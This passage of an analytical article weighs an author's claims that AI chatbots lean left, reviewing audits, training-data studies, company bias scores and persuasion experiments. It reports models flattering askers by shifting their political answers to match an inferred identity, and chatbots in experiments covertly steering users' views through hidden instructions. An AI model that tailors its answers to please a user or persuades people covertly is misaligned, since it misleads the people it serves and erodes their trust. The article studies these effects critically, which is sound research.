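Wynton Hall launched his book with an attack on Gemini, but three months later Gemini was by far the most balanced model in The Post's test. In the Brookings test, it was the only chatbot that consistently refused to take sides. These results don't excuse the list of senators that Wynton Hall obtained, but they show that the list is a poor guide to how Gemini usually handles politics. OpenAI would have given him a clearer current example of a lean. Gemini also shows that a company can get two-sided answers from a modern LLM if it wants them. Andrew Hall told Schaul he was surprised that the other companies hadn't caught up.

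### When the asker or the question changes

All the studies so far treat political lean as a trait of the model. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the lean depends on who is asking. Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass, a Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. Because Pew publishes how Democrats and Republicans answered its surveys, the researchers could tell which party each model's answers were closer to.

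All six models leaned left when they had no information about the asker. On the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, their answers were closer to Democrats' 70–77% of the time. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," that share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. By the researchers' main measure, the models' answers shifted eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat.

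Part of that asymmetry arises because a model whose answers already match the Democratic side on three questions in four has little room to move left. The researchers also suggest that models answer as if the person sending the questionnaire is on the left. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. This is suggestive, but Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's explanation of its answers may not match what actually produces them.

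This doesn't undermine Hall's first step, because someone who doesn't mention their politics still gets the left-leaning answer. His publisher's phrase about "hard-coding left-wing ideology" is harder to defend, since one sentence from the user was enough to reverse the result. The effect of a user's politics may be far smaller in everyday use. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) is a preliminary Princeton audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts just before the November midterms. It found that answers drawing on memory of earlier chats moved only 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

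A model's measured political lean also depends on the kind of question it is asked. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared two tests from Switzerland. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that candidates for parliament fill in so that voters can find a match. Barmettler gave it to 66 LLMs and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. The models generally agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The second test used 48 real referendums from 2021 to 2026. Eight leading models read a summary from the official voters' booklet and had to vote yes or no. Barmettler left Gemini out of this comparison because it refused 98% of the time. The eight models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP. They were 22 percentage points closer to Die Mitte than to the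 Social Democrats on the referendums, whereas they had been 4 points closer to the Social Democrats on Smartvote.

A plausible reason is that left-wing parties more often recommend voting for change, so a cautious model that tends to reject proposals will agree with them less, regardless of how it responds to their principles. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate.

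There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. It tested only eight models, and Smartvote allowed four answers where the referendums allowed two. Smartvote is also not very abstract, as it includes questions such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs. A more serious concern is that GPT-5.4, which voted with the winning side 97.9% of the time, may have memorized many of the results. Swiss voters often side with the centre parties, so a model that had memorized the outcomes would look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop on referendums held after a model's release, but had few of those to check.

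Other research on concrete decisions has found different results. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on more than 15,000 motions and initiatives from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models' votes placed them on the centre-left in all three countries, far from right-wing conservative parties, although most of the models were older and smaller than those in the Swiss study. In Denmark, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), chatbots' own answers were close to those of centre-left parties. But when researchers asked the chatbots to match fictitious voters with parties, they over-recommended one party on the far left, one in the centre and one on the free-market right. The lean seems to vary with the task more than Hall allows when he calls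 it "not even a question", but it would be premature to conclude that it disappears when real policies are at stake.

### The companies' own scores

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish bias scores, and neither relies on political quizzes. OpenAI described its method in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025. An AI grader checks a model's answers to about 500 prompts for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying a user's slant, dismissing a user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI combines these into one score, which it reported was 30% lower for GPT-5 than for its earlier models. A model could lower its score by refusing less often and still be just as left-leaning as before.

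Anthropic measures "even-handedness" with matched prompts. Claude writes, for example, one essay for a policy and one against it, and a model grades whether Claude put equal effort into both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 94% of pairs, according to results published in November 2025. The Post found that a later Claude model gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time. The two results are compatible, because Claude may write equally good essays for either side on request and still mention only one side when the user doesn't ask for a particular one.

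Brookings criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as opaque, and notes that OpenAI provides no way to reproduce its work and says little about how it chose the prompts. The criticism applies less to Anthropic, which has released its prompts and grading instructions. Both companies have since replaced the models they scored, and both used an LLM as the grader, which may share the lean it is supposed to detect.

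## Where the lean comes from and whether it changes users' minds

Most tests find at least some left lean in chatbots. Hall blames it on the training data, the licences companies buy from publishers, the people who rate and filter answers, and the politics of the staff. Researchers have found good evidence of a left skew in training data and some evidence that post-training adds to it. Hall's evidence about motives is much weaker.

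### Training data

Outsiders can't check Hall's claim directly on ChatGPT or Gemini, but some developers of smaller models publish their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the data used to train three of these smaller models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They picked models whose datasets don't overlap, so that a skew in all three couldn't come from one shared collection.

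The researchers drew random samples of English documents from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics. Two LLMs labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting all non-political documents as neutral. The table shows the results for 145,000 to 474,000 documents per dataset.

| Dataset | Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
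| Dolma 3 | Pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The LLMs' labels aren't very accurate, but the errors probably don't explain the leftward skew. On news articles that people had already labelled, the LLMs identified 75% of the right-leaning ones and only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so their labels may understate the skew. The researchers also sorted news articles by the politics of the outlets that published them, without using an LLM, and found a skew in the same direction in the three datasets they could check.

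This supports Hall's general point, and his point about Common Crawl in particular, since RefinedWeb is a filtered version of it. But the totals cover whole datasets, so they don't show how much of the skew comes from Wikipedia, Reddit or academic writing. Most of the text isn't political, and only about 5% of the pre-training documents took either side.

Does the skew produce the lean? Ceron and colleagues compared the two on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue they counted the documents that supported a policy (S) and those that opposed it (O), and calculated

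stance = (S − O) / (S + O).

With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, for example, the stance is 0.5. The researchers then put 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires to the models, each in 72 versions and 30 times per version, and calculated a comparable score from the answers. The correlation between the data's stance and the model's averaged 0.88, so the more strongly the training documents favoured a policy, the more strongly the model tended to favour it.

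These correlations fall short of proof. Each is based on only eight data points, and five of the seven that were averaged come from OLMo 3 at different stages of training. For Pythia the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The four pre-training datasets also correlate with one another at about 0.96, so OLMo 3's answers would probably match Falcon's training data nearly as well as its own. Any other influence that pushed all the models in the same direction could produce the same pattern.

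Ceron and colleagues claim only an association. Testing for a cause requires changing the data and seeing whether the model changes. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) cites some earlier work of this kind, in which further training on politically biased text shifted models' stances. So Hall is probably right that the data contributes, though nobody has measured how much of the lean in a commercial chatbot it accounts for.

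### Licensing deals

Hall argues that AI companies give left-of-centre publishers a "hidden subsidy" by paying for their archives. In his example on The Truth with Lisa Boothe, OpenAI pays one such publication $20 million for 30 years of archives. He says the chatbot then absorbs the publication's slant, while smaller conservative publications get no such offers. According to Fox News, he also argues that AI companies train on outlets such as The New York Times, The Atlantic and Reuters and largely exclude conservative ones.

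Hall is partly right about AI companies' deals with publishers. Semafor's *AI companies freeze out partisan media* reported in 2024 that Breitbart and the Daily Caller, another right-wing site, were missing out. Breitbart employs Hall, so it has a financial interest in his complaint. But OpenAI's partners ranged from centre-left to centre-right, including the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axel Springer (owner of Politico and Business Insider) and News Corp (owner of the right-leaning New York Post). OpenAI seems to have preferred established publishers to openly partisan ones, which isn't the same as preferring the left. Fortune (2025) notes that The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright violations, although the newspaper has since licensed its articles to Amazon.

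A publisher's articles may be in the training data even without a licensing deal, because AI companies also collect web pages with automated crawlers. *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk*, a press release reposted by the radio station KBEW 98 Country, reports that centre-left sites block specific AI crawlers in about 32% of interactions, roughly eight times the rate for conservative sites. If that is approximately right, companies can collect conservative articles more easily than centre-left ones, and some of the licences they pay for cover text that crawlers can't reach.

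The archives are also small compared with pre-training datasets. A newspaper that published 200 articles of 600 words every day for 30 years would have about 1.3 billion words, which is less than a tenth of 1% of a two-trillion-word dataset. Developers can give such text extra weight, and a licence may matter more when a chatbot looks up current news and quotes the publishers that signed deals. But Ceron and colleagues found a left skew in datasets that anyone can download, so the skew doesn't depend on these deals.

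### Human feedback and safety rules

Hall says less in his interviews about how companies rate and filter answers. When Boothe asked him how objective chatbots are, he explained the bias entirely by the training data. When he talks about filtering, he uses terms from social media, accusing Big Tech of "algorithm throttling and shadow bans" (hiding users' posts without telling them). The argument, applied to chatbots, is that a trust-and-safety team with one political outlook will class too many conservative positions as harmful, and that the moderation filters and RLHF ratings will then reproduce its judgment.

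One way to test this is to compare a base model with the post-trained version of the same model. Rozado's attempt was inconclusive because base models answer questionnaires badly. Weeber and colleagues report that other research has found base models to be often fairly neutral, and post-trained ones to be further left on economic and cultural questions.

OLMo 3's developers released its post-training data as well. The example conversations that the model learns to imitate had about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a far greater skew than in any of the pre-training sets. They also took a significantly stronger stance than the pre-training data on five of the eight issues. But the base model already leaned the same way on the issues as the later versions, only more weakly, so in this one model post-training seems to have strengthened an existing lean.

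Training could give chatbots a left-wing lean without anyone wanting to help Democrats, because developers train them to avoid prejudiced answers. Weeber and colleagues gave people and eleven LLMs descriptions of fictional individuals who differed in nationality, religion, gender and other details. One task asked how close they could imagine being to each person, from "should not come to Germany" to a member of the family. The human respondents were biased against Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries, while some models reversed this and rated Syrians above Poles. Post-trained models favoured marginalised groups particularly strongly, and the researchers suspect that mentioning such a group triggers behaviour learned in post-training. A conservative could reasonably call this result political, even if the developers had no political aim.

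The strongest evidence that the lean comes from post-training concerns countries rather than political parties. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven small models from American, French and Chinese developers. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They also swapped the countries' roles and the order in which they appeared. Their main analysis used only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually chose the other country when asked the opposite question.

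All but one of the base models were close to neutral. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction associated with the developer's home country or region. The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly neutral on China to favouring it by odds of about 18 to one, and was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. Six out of seven isn't conclusive, since a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, but a test that also counts the size of the shifts was statistically significant.

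This may not carry over to left and right in the United States. A developer has an obvious home side in a dispute between countries, but an American company has customers and regulators from both parties. American party politics is also common on the English-language web, so a model could pick up a lean on taxes or abortion from pre-training even if it picks up none on airspace disputes. OLMo 3's base model did show a lean on domestic issues. A neutral score may also only mean that the test failed to bring out a base model's preferences, which Bladon and Bent say they can't rule out.

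### Donations and intent

Hall's evidence about the people who build AI is mostly their political donations. By his count, reported by Fox News, 85% of political donations from staff at Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple go to Democrats. He also names Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates, Reid Hoffman and Laurene Powell Jobs as major Democratic backers in 2024.

US campaigns must report the employers of their larger donors, so anyone could check the percentage against federal records if they knew what Hall had counted. Fox News gives neither the election years nor his method, and both matter because a few very large donations can outweigh thousands of small ones. A large Democratic majority is plausible, but the 85% figure is Hall's own. It also fits his argument poorly, because it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and includes many employees who don't work on AI. None of the four donors runs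 a company that makes a leading chatbot. Hoffman has the closest connection, as an early backer of OpenAI.

Even perfect donation figures wouldn't establish that the donors slanted a model on purpose. To do that, someone has to choose a dataset, write an instruction or approve a release because of its political effect. Evidence would be guidelines telling raters to mark down conservative arguments, internal messages in which staff notice a lean and decide to keep it, or testimony from people who did the work. The Gemini image instructions are closer to such evidence than Hall's donation figures, since Google wrote them deliberately, but their purpose was to show a range of people.

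Elon Musk's Grok is one of the clearest cases of an owner steering a chatbot, and it comes from the political right. In a column for The Hill, the commentator Lindsey Granger cites it as evidence that the people making the edits matter as well as the data. Grok and Gab's Arya are therefore a useful test of Hall's claim. If the builders' politics decided a chatbot's lean, both should lean right. But in The Washington Post's test both leaned left, and the most balanced model came from Google, one of the four companies in Hall's donation figure.

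So the builders' politics were a poor predictor of those results. Owners can change what a model writes, as Arya's conservative questionnaire scores and Grok's "MechaHitler" episode suggest, but they apparently find it harder to change its ordinary political answers. That fits Hall's argument about training data better than his argument about motives. The test is imperfect because outsiders don't know how hard either company tried to change those answers, and a small company like Gab may well have started from another developer's model.

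### Whether slanted answers change minds

Hall cites a University of Washington experiment to show that bias affects users. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 with different hidden instructions, and the researchers didn't tell participants that a chatbot might be slanted.

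In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One of the conservative topics was covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. On the conservative topics, the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats with the conservative chatbot as for Democrats with the neutral one. Republicans with the liberal chatbot had about 2.2 times the odds of a more liberal shift.

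In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

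Some details support Hall's argument. Only 54% of people with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and the study found no sign that recognising it protected them, although the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. The neutral chatbot also moved members of both parties to the left on the two topics that liberals usually support, multifamily housing and an old wildlife-protection law. That looks like the effect Hall fears from an ordinary chatbot. But the study had no comparison group that learned about the topics without a chatbot, so the facts themselves may have persuaded people.

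The experiment is less informative about everyday use because Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects and gave the partisan chatbots explicit instructions on the topics. When the researchers gave the three versions the Political Compass test, the neutral one declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6%, and the liberal one on none.

A larger and longer experiment found that covert persuasion had a much smaller effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert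 argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Secrecy can't be the whole reason for the small effect in the field experiment, because the Washington chatbots' slant was hidden too. A likelier reason is that Fisher and colleagues had people discuss the topic and asked for their opinions straight afterwards. In the field experiment, the policy had to come up first, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The field experiment is much closer to the situation Hall describes, in which people use a chatbot for many things and come across its politics along the way.

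Large effects also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI initially moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points, but the shift was only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli compares such results with what has happened outside the laboratory and finds no evidence so far that AI is persuading people there.

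Hall could fairly answer that one policy over eight weeks is a narrow test. A lean across many subjects might add up over several years, and a single point can decide a close election. Slanted media can have larger effects than that. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But those viewers had chosen to watch a news channel, and watching one involves far more politics than asking a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet.

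The field experiment also did not test whether a chatbot can make users surer of what they already think, because its chatbot always argued against the user's existing view. A chatbot with a constant left lean would agree with many of its users and might have that effect. Hall's greatest concern, the effect on young people, is harder to judge from this research. Fisher and colleagues recruited only adults, with an average age of 39, so their results are a poor guide to how a fourteen-year-old with no settled view on taxes would respond.
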